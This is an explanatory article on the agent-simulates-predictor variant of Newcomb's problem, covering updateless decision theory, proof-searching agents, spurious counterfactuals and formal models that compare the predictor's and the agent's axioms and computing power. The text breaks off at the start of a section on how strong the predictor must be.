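# The Agent-Simulates-Predictor Problem and the Limits of Updateless Reasoning

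## Newcomb's problem and agents that reason about their own programs

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent makes a choice that somebody else has already predicted. In the variant, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. The problem grew out of an effort, under way on the forum LessWrong since about 2009, to define good decisions for agents that are computer programs whose code others can read. The agents developed in this effort do well in Newcomb's problem but badly in the variant.

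### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick imagines a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. An agent stands before two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000, and the large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). The predictor has already made its forecast and gone. It put the million in the large box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

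| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what is already in the large box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes to expect given that the agent takes them. It recommends one-boxing because one-boxing is strong evidence that the large box is full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which gives one-boxing an evidential expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

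Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that philosophers have debated the problem for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus. Neal sides with the causal theory and argues that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor works from statistical patterns in people's backgrounds. The exception is a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts almost perfectly. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and even the causal theory recommends one-boxing, because the choice of a simulated agent does cause the box to be full. That argument depends on the simulation being conscious, so it may not apply to simple programs. But simulating a program is routine, unlike simulating a human being, because anyone who has the program's text can run it.

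### Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

Most of the later work builds on an approach that Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which starts from the view that one-boxing is correct. Dai models the agent as a program that receives everything it remembers and perceives as one input and returns an action as output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program. To choose an action, the agent considers what would happen throughout the world if its program returned each possible output for this input. This includes the effects everywhere the world runs the agent's program or another program that always gives the same result. The agent therefore takes a predictor's working copy of it into account, even though its physical action has no causal effect on that copy.

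Dai's agent also never updates on its input in the usual way, which would mean ruling out the possibilities that the input excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The proposal was therefore later named updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by its prior beliefs. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. Causal and evidential decision theory instead pick the best action by the beliefs the agent holds after observing.

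In Dai's first example, a predictor asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it refuses, because it has nothing to gain by paying. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing is worth $0.

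McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For each policy f, compute

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · V(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, V(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the prior probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). Dai's 2009 version had chosen the output for each input separately, and Dai amended it the next year, because an agent that chooses piecemeal can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that the agent sees a coin land and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if its pick differs from what it would have picked had the coin landed the other way. The piecemeal agent may settle on $10 if it expects its counterpart to say $10. An agent that chooses the whole policy at once says $20 both times.

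*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a general reason to prefer choosing among policies to updating. "Respond to each observation as an updating agent would" is itself a policy, so an agent that chooses among policies can always do what an updating agent would, but the reverse is not always true. The argument is sound, given its assumption that the agent can survey every policy in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) objects that a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self may not know enough to decide everything.

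This apparatus makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, because the agent observes nothing that varies and a policy is therefore just an action. The decision depends on M, which has to settle what the agent should believe about the large box on the supposition that its own program returns "one-box". Dai left that question to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

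### An agent that searches for proofs

One way to fill the gap is to let the agent prove things. Vladimir Slepnev did this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Write U() for the world program, which takes no input and returns the agent's payoff, and A() for the agent's program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Newcomb's problem is then a few lines long:

```
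U():
    if A() = 1, let large = 1000000; otherwise let large = 0
    if A() = 1, return large
    otherwise, return large + 1000
```

The first line is the predictor, which runs A() and fills the box according to the result. The remaining lines are the agent's choice, which also runs A(). Since the same program gives the same answer both times, only two of the four payoffs can occur, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

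The agent has the full text of U() and of A(). (A program can contain its own text by a standard trick called quining.) But it cannot just run U(), because U() runs A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. It can instead reason about the text, which requires axioms.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can also express statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves. ZFC, the set theory on which mathematicians usually base the rest of mathematics, is stronger because it proves everything about numbers that PA does and more, including that PA is consistent. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness requires more, since a system can prove a falsehood without contradicting itself.

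Slepnev's proof-based agent searches for theorems of the form "A()=a implies U()=u" with proofs up to some maximum length, then returns the action a with the largest u it has found. In Newcomb's problem it quickly finds two such theorems, because substituting A()=1 into the text of U() gives 1,000,000 and substituting A()=2 gives 1,000. Neither proof requires analyzing the code of A(). The agent compares the two values, returns 1 and receives 1,000,000.

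In logic, an implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent one-boxes, "A()=2 implies U()=u" is true for every u, including a billion. A reader of Slepnev's post explained why the agent still doesn't find a proof that two-boxing pays a billion. Suppose the agent found proofs of two different payoffs for the action it does not take. Together they would prove that it does not take that action, and from this it could prove that the action yields any payoff, including one higher than every other on the list. The agent would then take the action, which contradicts the assumption that it does not. So the agent finds only the two easy theorems, provided that the length limit leaves room for the extra steps and that PA is consistent.

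The agent cannot use this argument to prove that it will one-box and so refute two-boxing. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A step-by-step trace of the agent's whole search would also prove what it does, but that proof is too long for the search to find. The agent weighs both options only because it cannot prove which one it will take.

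### Spurious counterfactuals

Slepnev's agent collects every proof within its limit before it acts. A small change to this design makes it fail, as a simple standard example shows. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program pays the value of the bill it takes. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant present, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y", with x and y drawn from 0, 5 and 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, given enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

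The reason is Löb's theorem: if a system such as PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will find a proof, and the agent will take the $5. That makes the first half of P true, since the agent does get $5, and the second half true, since its premise is false. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

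A statement of the form "if I did X, the result would be Y" is a spurious counterfactual when it is true only because the agent does not do X. Further reasoning cannot refute it, because the agent's own behaviour makes it true. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent is slightly rigged, because it treats the two bills differently. A more even-handed agent that tries short proofs first and acts on what they show would take the $10 here. But spurious proofs can also be short, and a more complicated world program hardly lengthens them, though it does lengthen the genuine proofs.

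Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. One commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that believes action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both of its beliefs are true when read as logical implications. Making the agent slightly unreliable, so that every action has some chance of happening, does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would be going wrong. Its expectation about going right is well defined but useless.

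The usual patch, which looks perverse, is to have the agent take any action it can prove it will not take. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev published a version he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, and so whether any statement has a proof. With it, the agent no longer needs an arbitrary limit on proof length. The agent first checks whether its axioms prove "A()≠a" for any action a. If they do, it immediately returns that a, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Otherwise, it looks for a proven payoff for each action and returns the action with the highest payoff.

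If the axioms are sound, the first rule never fires, because a proof that the agent will not take an action would make the agent take it, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. This means no action can have two different proven payoffs, since together they would prove that the agent does not take it. In Newcomb's problem, the text of U() already supplies a proof of $1,000,000 for one-boxing and of $1,000 for two-boxing. The agent can therefore prove no other payoffs, and it one-boxes. With the two bills, sound axioms cannot prove that the $10 bill pays nothing, because that proof and the easy proof that it pays $10 would together refute taking it, and the agent would then take it. Slepnev at first wrote that the axioms would be inconsistent if the rule fired, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Axioms can prove something false about a program without being inconsistent.

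The patch protects only an agent's reasoning about itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, applies a proof search to a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA easily proves that the program does not return "Med", and hence that if it did, it would get 3. If the search considers "Med" before "High", it selects "Med" as the best option. The patched agent also has no basis for choosing when some action has no provable payoff, and Slepnev's version gives up in that case.

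Newcomb's problem avoids this second difficulty because the predictor runs A(), so the proofs don't need to examine how A() works internally. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak to find the proofs it needs when others in the environment are also searching for proofs about what the agent will do. A predictor with too little computing power to run A() has to reason about it through proof search or something similar.

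## The problem: an agent that can compute its own prediction

Gary Drescher posed a problem about such a predictor in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011. Drescher had distilled it from scenarios that Wei Dai and others were discussing, which were based on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Drescher's problem uses the boxes and payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows in general terms which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has, and it forecasts the choice from that rather than from a detailed simulation. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full.

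In the program for the ordinary problem, the predictor ran A(), so an agent that tried to run the whole world program would have started an endless loop. Here the predictor only reasons about A(), and its reasoning ends after a limited number of steps, so the agent can carry out the same steps and learn the prediction. The predictor is like a person with pencil and paper who has to predict the output of a very fast program. The person may understand the principle behind the program but cannot follow its calculations line by line.

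### Why the agent takes both boxes

The agent's argument has four premises:

1. The agent can compute the prediction, because it can simulate the predictor from start to finish.
2. A computed prediction has a probability of 1. What the predictor's program returns is a mathematical fact, and an agent that can derive the fact has no doubt left about it.
3. Supposing that the agent acts in one way or another cannot change a probability of 1. If a statement is certain, the combination of its being false and the agent's one-boxing has probability 0. Given one-boxing, the statement is therefore still certain, and the same holds given two-boxing. (This assumes that the agent gives each action some chance of happening, since otherwise the conditional probability is undefined.)
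4. If the large box has the same contents either way, two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the third premise. Let p₁ be the probability that the large box is full given that the agent one-boxes, and p₂ the probability that it is full given that the agent two-boxes. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

$1,000,000 × (p₁ − p₂) − $1,000.

One-boxing is better whenever p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the difference is 0.98. In Drescher's problem, p₁ and p₂ are either both 1 or both 0, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

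The agent can reach this conclusion without finishing the simulation. It only needs to know that one of the two forecasts is derivable, because two-boxing pays more in either case. Causal decision theorists argue similarly in the ordinary problem, but they need the premise that a choice cannot affect what is already in the box. This agent needs no premise about causes. It is willing to treat its choice as evidence about the prediction, but finds that the choice no longer provides any.

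### Why the predictor leaves the box empty

The predictor knows that the agent follows updateless decision theory and will simulate the predictor. It cannot trace that simulation, but it doesn't need to, because the argument for two-boxing holds whichever forecast the agent finds. The predictor therefore expects two-boxing and leaves the large box empty. The agent correctly learns from its simulation that the predictor forecast two-boxing, takes both boxes, and receives $1,000.

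The predictor's forecast is correct, the agent's simulation of it is accurate, and an agent facing an empty box does get $1,000 more by taking the other box too. The agent still misses $1,000,000, because it can compute the prediction. Drescher complains that it would have done better with a different decision theory, one that one-boxes here and that the predictor can tell will one-box. The predictor has to be able to tell, because an agent that one-boxes on an impulse the predictor could not foresee gets an empty box.

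### Why ignoring observations is no remedy

This loss resembles the kind that updateless decision theory prevents. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that causal and evidential decision theory then agree on taking both. Once the agent has seen what the boxes hold, even evidential decision theory counts two-boxing as the better news. An updateless agent does better because it compares policies as if it had not yet looked. The predictor fills the large box if the agent's policy is to one-box even when it can see that the box is full, so the agent follows that policy and leaves the $1,000 behind.

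The same remedy fails in Drescher's problem because the agent has not seen anything. In the formula EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · V(E), an observation enters only as an input to the policy f. Here that input is the same whatever the predictor forecast, so disregarding it changes nothing. The forecast enters through M, the probability of each history of the world if the agent follows f. An agent with enough computing power calculates M accurately enough to assign zero probability to any history in which the predictor returns anything other than its actual forecast.

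Dai's first example already depended on whether the agent can compute its own prediction. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the world program for the coin-toss bet calls a prediction function, and the agent has to look inside that function to see how its own output affects the forecast. Dai concludes that the agent pays the $100, assuming its "mathematical intuition" assigns a sufficiently higher probability to a forecast of payment if it chooses to pay. If the agent can instead compute the function's output directly, the forecast is equally likely whatever it chooses, and it has no reason to pay.

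The problem therefore requires distinguishing between two kinds of knowledge. How a coin landed is an empirical fact, which an agent has to observe. The ten-thousandth digit of pi is a logical fact, which already follows from what the agent knows but takes work to compute. An agent can be updateless about empirical facts while still updating on logical ones. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, treats the results of computations as "logical observations" and finds that they create the same conflict as ordinary observations. Before computing a result, the agent gives some weight to worlds where the result is different, and afterwards it gives them none, so its earlier self may want to commit its later self to a choice the later self would reject.

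According to *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, in the models that define updatelessness exactly, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing. It can avoid the conflict over empirical facts simply by choosing a complete policy at the outset, which its later selves can follow without thinking. An agent that learns logic as it goes cannot do this, because its later selves know more than it does and it cannot hold a policy that covers every result they might compute. Instead, it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to a more powerful successor that it does not understand.

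It is also unclear what the agent should imagine when it sets a logical fact aside. Unlike the result of a coin flip, a digit of pi could not have been different without contradiction. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2014), raised this difficulty with a commenter who wanted to replace the coin in Dai's example with a digit of pi and give the two possibilities equal weight. One of the two worlds is logically inconsistent, and Slepnev asked how anyone could know that a second method of calculating the digit would give the same answer in that world, instead of making the calculator blow up.

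The agent also cannot always go back to what it believed earlier. An agent that updates by the standard rules of probability can return to its prior and choose a policy from there. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs, does not form its beliefs by updating a prior in this way. Benson-Tilsen asks for a prior that takes in no new logical facts when the agent computes it more precisely, yet still represents the consequences of different policies. These requirements are in tension because the consequences of a policy depend partly on logical facts. In Drescher's problem, the prior would have to include the fact that the predictor reasons about the agent's policy, but not what the predictor concludes.

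### Four policies

Suppose for a moment that the agent could treat the forecast as something it sees. It would then have four policies to choose from, since it could take either action after either forecast. Slepnev's 2014 post represents decision problems as game trees for a single player. Some branches are matters of chance, others are the player's decisions, and the player may be unable to tell certain points in the tree apart. Slepnev set Drescher's problem aside as one that such trees cannot capture, because uncertainty about logic is the whole point of it. A commenter called lackofcheese drew a tree for it anyway, with one decision point for each forecast. With the payoffs worked out, the policies compare as follows:

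| Policy | Probability that the predictor expects one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | 0 | $1,000 |
| Match the prediction | x | $1,000 + $999,000x |
| Oppose the prediction | y | $1,001,000y |

The probabilities x and y are unknown because Drescher's description does not determine them. If the agent matches the prediction, either prediction will come true, so the predictor's accuracy does not determine which one it makes. That depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. A proof would lead it to fill the box, and the agent would then one-box. By Löb's theorem, the predictor finds such a proof if its search is long enough, so x is 1. Suppose instead that it fills the box unless it can prove that the agent will two-box. The same reasoning yields a proof of two-boxing,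 so x is 0.

If the agent does the opposite of whatever is predicted, either prediction will be false, so no predictor can be accurate about it. A predictor with sound axioms that fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes will never find such a proof, because the proof would establish a falsehood. It therefore leaves the box empty, so y is 0, and the agent one-boxes and gets nothing.

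Always one-boxing does at least as well as matching the prediction for every value of x. It also beats opposing the prediction unless y exceeds 1000/1001 (about 99.9%), which would mean the predictor almost always fills the box for an agent that then takes both. Lackofcheese guessed that the usual reading of the problem makes x and y both 0, in which case always one-boxing does better than both alternatives.

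In reply, Slepnev suggested removing the unknowns with a rule from Drescher's version of the transparent-box problem, where the predictor considers only what the agent would do if it saw the large box full. Under that rule, x is 1 and y is 0. An agent that matches the prediction then does as well as one that always one-boxes, and an agent that opposes it can no longer create a paradox.

Under any of these readings, an agent that compares the policies before it computes the forecast should choose "always one-box". It expects $1,000,000 from that policy and $1,000 from always two-boxing, because the predictor will work out which policy it follows. If the agent computes the forecast first, it compares two actions with the contents of the box held constant, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more. "Before" refers to the order of the agent's reasoning, since the predictor has already filled the box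 or left it empty in both cases.

Someone outside the problem can easily draw the table by putting in different agents and seeing how each fares. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* contrasts this with the position of the agent itself, for which things simply are as they are. To remedy this, it proposes that the agent choose a policy from an early state of its beliefs, in which the forecast is still unknown. Lackofcheese acknowledged a similar gap. Once someone has drawn a tree, its best policy is uncontroversial, but a decision theory also has to justify using that tree for the problem.

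### Running the simulation and ignoring the result

One early suggestion in the discussion of Drescher's problem was that the agent could run the simulation and then ignore the result. This would work because the predictor does not need to follow the simulation if the agent's action does not depend on it. The predictor can deduce from a general description of the agent that it will one-box, and so fills the box. The agent then computes that the million is there, but still takes only the large box and passes up a guaranteed $1,000. The extra computing power therefore hurts the agent only if it acts on what it computes.

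The difficulty is to find a general rule that produces this behaviour. A programmer could tell the agent to one-box in this particular problem, but Slepnev wanted a theory that gets the case right without special instructions. The proof-searching agents of the time could not follow the suggestion. One reader asked what would happen if such an agent proved that relying on any proof above a certain length would earn it only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this but had no way to act on the result. Its program takes the action with the highest proven payoff and has no step for disregarding one proof because of another.

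A rule of ignoring all computed results would be too broad. If the contents of the large box depended on a digit of pi instead of a forecast, and the box cost $500,000, the agent should compute the digit before deciding whether to buy it. Ignoring too much also leaves an agent dependent on its early beliefs, even when they are poor. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of "trapped priors", initial beliefs that later evidence cannot correct.

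A more promising rule would be to ignore only results that depend on the agent's choice. But this agent tests for dependence by asking whether a different choice would change the probability of the result, and once it has computed the result, the answer is always no. The test therefore treats the predictor's forecast as independent of the agent's choice, just like a digit of pi.

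## Proof-searching agents: computing power against stronger axioms

In Drescher's informal argument, a slow predictor foresees the choice of an agent that thinks for far longer than the predictor does. Formal models make this possible by giving the predictor stronger axioms. Proof strength (how much a system of axioms can prove) differs from how long a program can search for proofs. PA cannot prove its own consistency however long the search, while ZFC proves PA's consistency in a fixed number of lines. But if the only proof of a result is a record of a very long calculation, a program with a short search will not find it, whatever its axioms.

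Write F() for the predictor's program, which returns 1 if it fills the large box and 2 if it leaves the box empty. The world program then differs from the one for the ordinary problem only in its first line, which used to call A():

```
U():
    if F() = 1, let large = 1000000; otherwise let large = 0
    if A() = 1, return large
    otherwise, return large + 1000
```

### A short search with one extra axiom

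Slepnev's 2011 post, *Example decision theory problem*, gave a model of this kind for the problem Drescher had described. The agent is the proof-based agent from the ordinary problem, with its proofs limited to M symbols. The predictor checks only proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, but it has all the agent's axioms plus one stating that those axioms are consistent. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the large box accordingly.

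The gap between M and N has to be wide. To work out the forecast, the agent needs a proof that records the predictor's whole search, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with N. The predictor cannot possibly record the agent's much longer search in N symbols. It can, however, reason as follows:

1. The predictor will stop after putting some amount X in the large box, either $0 or $1,000,000. The agent has time to trace this, so it will find a proof that the box holds X.
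2. Substituting X into the text of U(), the agent will prove "A()=1 implies U()=X" and "A()=2 implies U()=X+1000".
3. Suppose that the agent one-boxes anyway. It takes the action with the highest proven payoff, so it must also have found a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=Y" for some Y of at least X+1000.
4. If the agent one-boxes, its axioms prove that it does, since a complete record of its run is a proof (though one longer than M). Its axioms then prove both U()=X and U()=Y, which is a contradiction.
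5. By the extra axiom, the agent's axioms are consistent. So the agent two-boxes.

The predictor can make this argument without knowing X, so it can finish before deciding what goes in the box. The argument is also short, because M appears in it only as a number, which takes far fewer symbols to write than a search of that size takes to record. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. The agent traces the predictor, proves that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing $1,000, and takes both boxes. The result is the same if the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing and fills the box when it finds one, because the agent can trace that search too, and two-boxing still pays $1,000 more.

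Only step 5 uses the extra axiom. Without it, the predictor can conclude only that either the agent two-boxes or its axioms are inconsistent. One reader of Slepnev's post noted that a predictor without the extra axiom cannot prove anything about the agent's choice. The agent could also find any proof the predictor found and, as in the ordinary problem, an agent that could prove what it will do would do the opposite.

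The outcome then depends on what the predictor does if it finds no proof, which Slepnev's description doesn't specify, as another reader pointed out. If the predictor leaves the box empty by default, the agent gets $1,000 as before. If it fills the box by default, the agent computes that the million is there, takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. So when the axioms are equal and the box is filled by default, the extra computing power is worth $1,000 to the agent. The predictor's extra axiom turns that power into a handicap, because the predictor can then prove how the agent will use it.

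The reader who made the point about equal axioms also called the predictor's advantage unfair, since the agent cannot have a matching axiom stating that the predictor's system is consistent. If it did, both systems would be inconsistent. Suppose that systems S and T each prove the other consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could verify the finite proof of a contradiction in S and so prove S inconsistent. Since T also proves S consistent, T would be inconsistent too. S can carry out this reasoning, and S proves that T is consistent, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S is then inconsistent, and by the same argument so is T. If both systems are consistent, then, at most one can prove the other consistent, and in Slepnev's model the predictor's system proves the agent's consistent.

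### What stronger axioms can prove about a long computation

Patrick LaVictoire's two models show the effect of reversing the direction of trust between the agent and the predictor. In the first, the agent has stronger axioms and the predictor can search longer for proofs. The second swaps these advantages.

The agent in both models is a version of modal UDT, named after the modal logic that describes provability. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each, it looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If every search fails, it two-boxes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that, because the agent starts with the best outcome, it gets an outcome at least as good as any it can prove it will get. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent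 one-boxes or that it two-boxes, acts on the first proof it finds, and leaves the box empty if it finds neither.

Both results rest on a lemma. Let A() be a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a proof, about log N symbols long, that A() stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about that length that A() returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it returns 1. (The logarithm of N is roughly its number of digits, so the proof can be short even when the computation is enormous.)

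The proof has two halves:

- If PA proves that A() returns 1, then it does. ZFC proves that everything PA proves about numbers is true, and this is one instance.
- If A() returns 1, then PA proves it. The program stops within N steps, and a list of those steps is a PA proof of the result. ZFC does not have to write out the list. It needs only the general theorem that every finished computation has one.

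LaVictoire estimated that the list would grow in proportion to N. A reader objected that it grows faster, because a program that has run for t steps may have filled t places in its memory. The obvious proof writes out the whole memory after every step, which takes on the order of N² symbols. The correction does not affect the lemma, which puts no limit on the length of the PA proof.

### When the agent has the stronger axioms

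In the successful case, which LaVictoire calls "agent trusts predictor", the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. An unlimited search never ends if no proof exists, so the predictor needs a halting oracle to determine that there is none.

1. The agent's search is vast but has a limit built into it, so ZFC has a short proof that it stops. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that A()=1 exactly when PA proves A()=1.
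2. If A()=1, the predictor will therefore find a proof of one-boxing. It will not find a proof of two-boxing first, because PA proves nothing false. If A()=2, no proof of one-boxing exists. So ZFC has short proofs of "A()=1 implies F()=1" and "A()=2 implies F()=2".
3. Substituting these into the text of U() gives "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000". Both proofs fit within N symbols if N is large enough.
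4. The agent's search for a payoff of $1,001,000 fails. If it found a proof that some action pays this much, it would take that action, and ZFC could prove that it had. Together with line 3, ZFC would then prove two different values for U(). So if ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists.
5. The agent next looks for $1,000,000. For the same reason it finds no proof that two-boxing pays this, but it does find the proof in line 3 that one-boxing does. It one-boxes.
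6. The agent's search has now ended, so a list of its steps is a PA proof that it one-boxes. The predictor finds a proof and fills the box.

The agent earns the million without learning what the forecast is. It proves only that the forecast will match its action, whatever that action is. F()=1 follows from the agent's choice, but proving that choice directly means recording the agent's entire search, which takes more than N symbols.

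### When the predictor has the stronger axioms

With the roles swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent searches PA proofs without limit. This is "agent simulates predictor" in LaVictoire's terms, and the outcome is the one Drescher described.

1. The predictor's search now has the built-in limit, so the lemma applies to F(). ZFC has a short proof that F()=1 exactly when PA proves F()=1. The same holds for F()=2.
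2. Suppose F()=1. Then PA proves it, and so proves "A()=2 implies U()=1001000". The agent's search for $1,001,000 succeeds. It cannot succeed by finding a proof that one-boxing pays this much, because the agent would then one-box and receive $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent two-boxes.
3. Suppose F()=2. Then PA proves "A()=2 implies U()=1000" and "A()=1 implies U()=0". The agent's searches for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 fail, since it would act on any proof they turned up and get at most $1,000. The search for $1,000 succeeds. It cannot turn up a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000, which would again be false once the agent acted on it. So the agent two-boxes.
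4. Lines 2 and 3 cover both possible forecasts, and ZFC can go through them in a short proof. So ZFC has a short proof of A()=2.
5. The predictor finds a proof of two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

After the swap, the agent can no longer prove line 2 of the successful case, "A()=1 implies F()=1". The ZFC agent proved it from two facts about the predictor: PA would have a proof of whatever the agent did, and PA would prove nothing false. The PA agent has no equivalent of either fact. The predictor stops after N symbols, and the shortest ZFC proof that an agent with an unlimited search one-boxes may be longer than that. PA also cannot prove that ZFC is sound, so it cannot rule out that the predictor would "prove" that a one-boxing agent two-boxes.

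A longer search would not supply the missing implication either. PA proves F()=2, because the predictor's search is a finite calculation. If PA also proved "A()=1 implies F()=1", it would prove that the agent does not one-box. It would then prove that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent would one-box, contradicting the earlier result. So if PA is sound, it cannot prove the implication. The PA agent can prove what the forecast is but not that it is correct, while the ZFC agent is in the opposite position.

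### The same result without length limits

LaVictoire's proofs mix limited and unlimited searches, which makes them somewhat untidy because every argument has to fit within N symbols. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removing the limits and giving the agent and the predictor different oracles instead.

A Π1 statement has the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check φ(n) for any single n. "PA is consistent" is an example, since it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. A halting oracle can decide whether a Π1 statement is true by telling whether a search for a counterexample ever stops. The system PA+Π1 adds every true Π1 statement to PA as an axiom, so it works like PA with a halting oracle. To find out what PA+Π1 can prove, a program needs a second-level oracle, which can tell whether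 programs that use a halting oracle ever stop.

The lemma now concerns any statement φ built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ. If PA+Π1 proves φ, then φ is true, because ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound. For the converse, φ can be rewritten as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative joins Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements by "and". If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. Its unnegated Π1 statements are then true, so they are axioms of PA+Π1. Each of its negated Π1 statements has a counterexample, which PA can verify by calculation. So PA+Π1 proves the whole alternative, and therefore φ.

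A statement about what an agent with an ordinary halting oracle does is of this kind, because the agent's action depends only on which proofs exist, and "no such proof exists" is Π1. The two earlier arguments therefore still work. An agent that uses ZFC and a halting oracle can prove that a predictor with PA+Π1 will forecast its action correctly, so the agent one-boxes. After the swap, the predictor proves in ZFC that the agent two-boxes both if F()=1 and if F()=2, so it leaves the box empty.

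| Model | Agent | Predictor | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev | Basic axioms, proofs up to length M | Same axioms plus their consistency, proofs up to length N | $1,000 |
| LaVictoire, agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, no limit | $1,000,000 |
| LaVictoire, agent simulates predictor | PA, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to length N | $1,000 |
| Oracles, agent trusts predictor | ZFC, halting oracle | PA+Π1, second-level oracle | $1,000,000 |
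| Oracles, agent simulates predictor | PA+Π1, second-level oracle | ZFC, halting oracle | $1,000 |

In each row, the party with more computing power can calculate what the other does, while the party with stronger axioms can reason about the other without repeating its calculation. The agent gets the million when it has the stronger axioms.

### How strong the predictor has to be

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests whether a predictor can succeed with a smaller advantage than ZFC has over PA. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. The predictor reasons in PA+100 and tries to predict an agent that uses only the first few of these systems.

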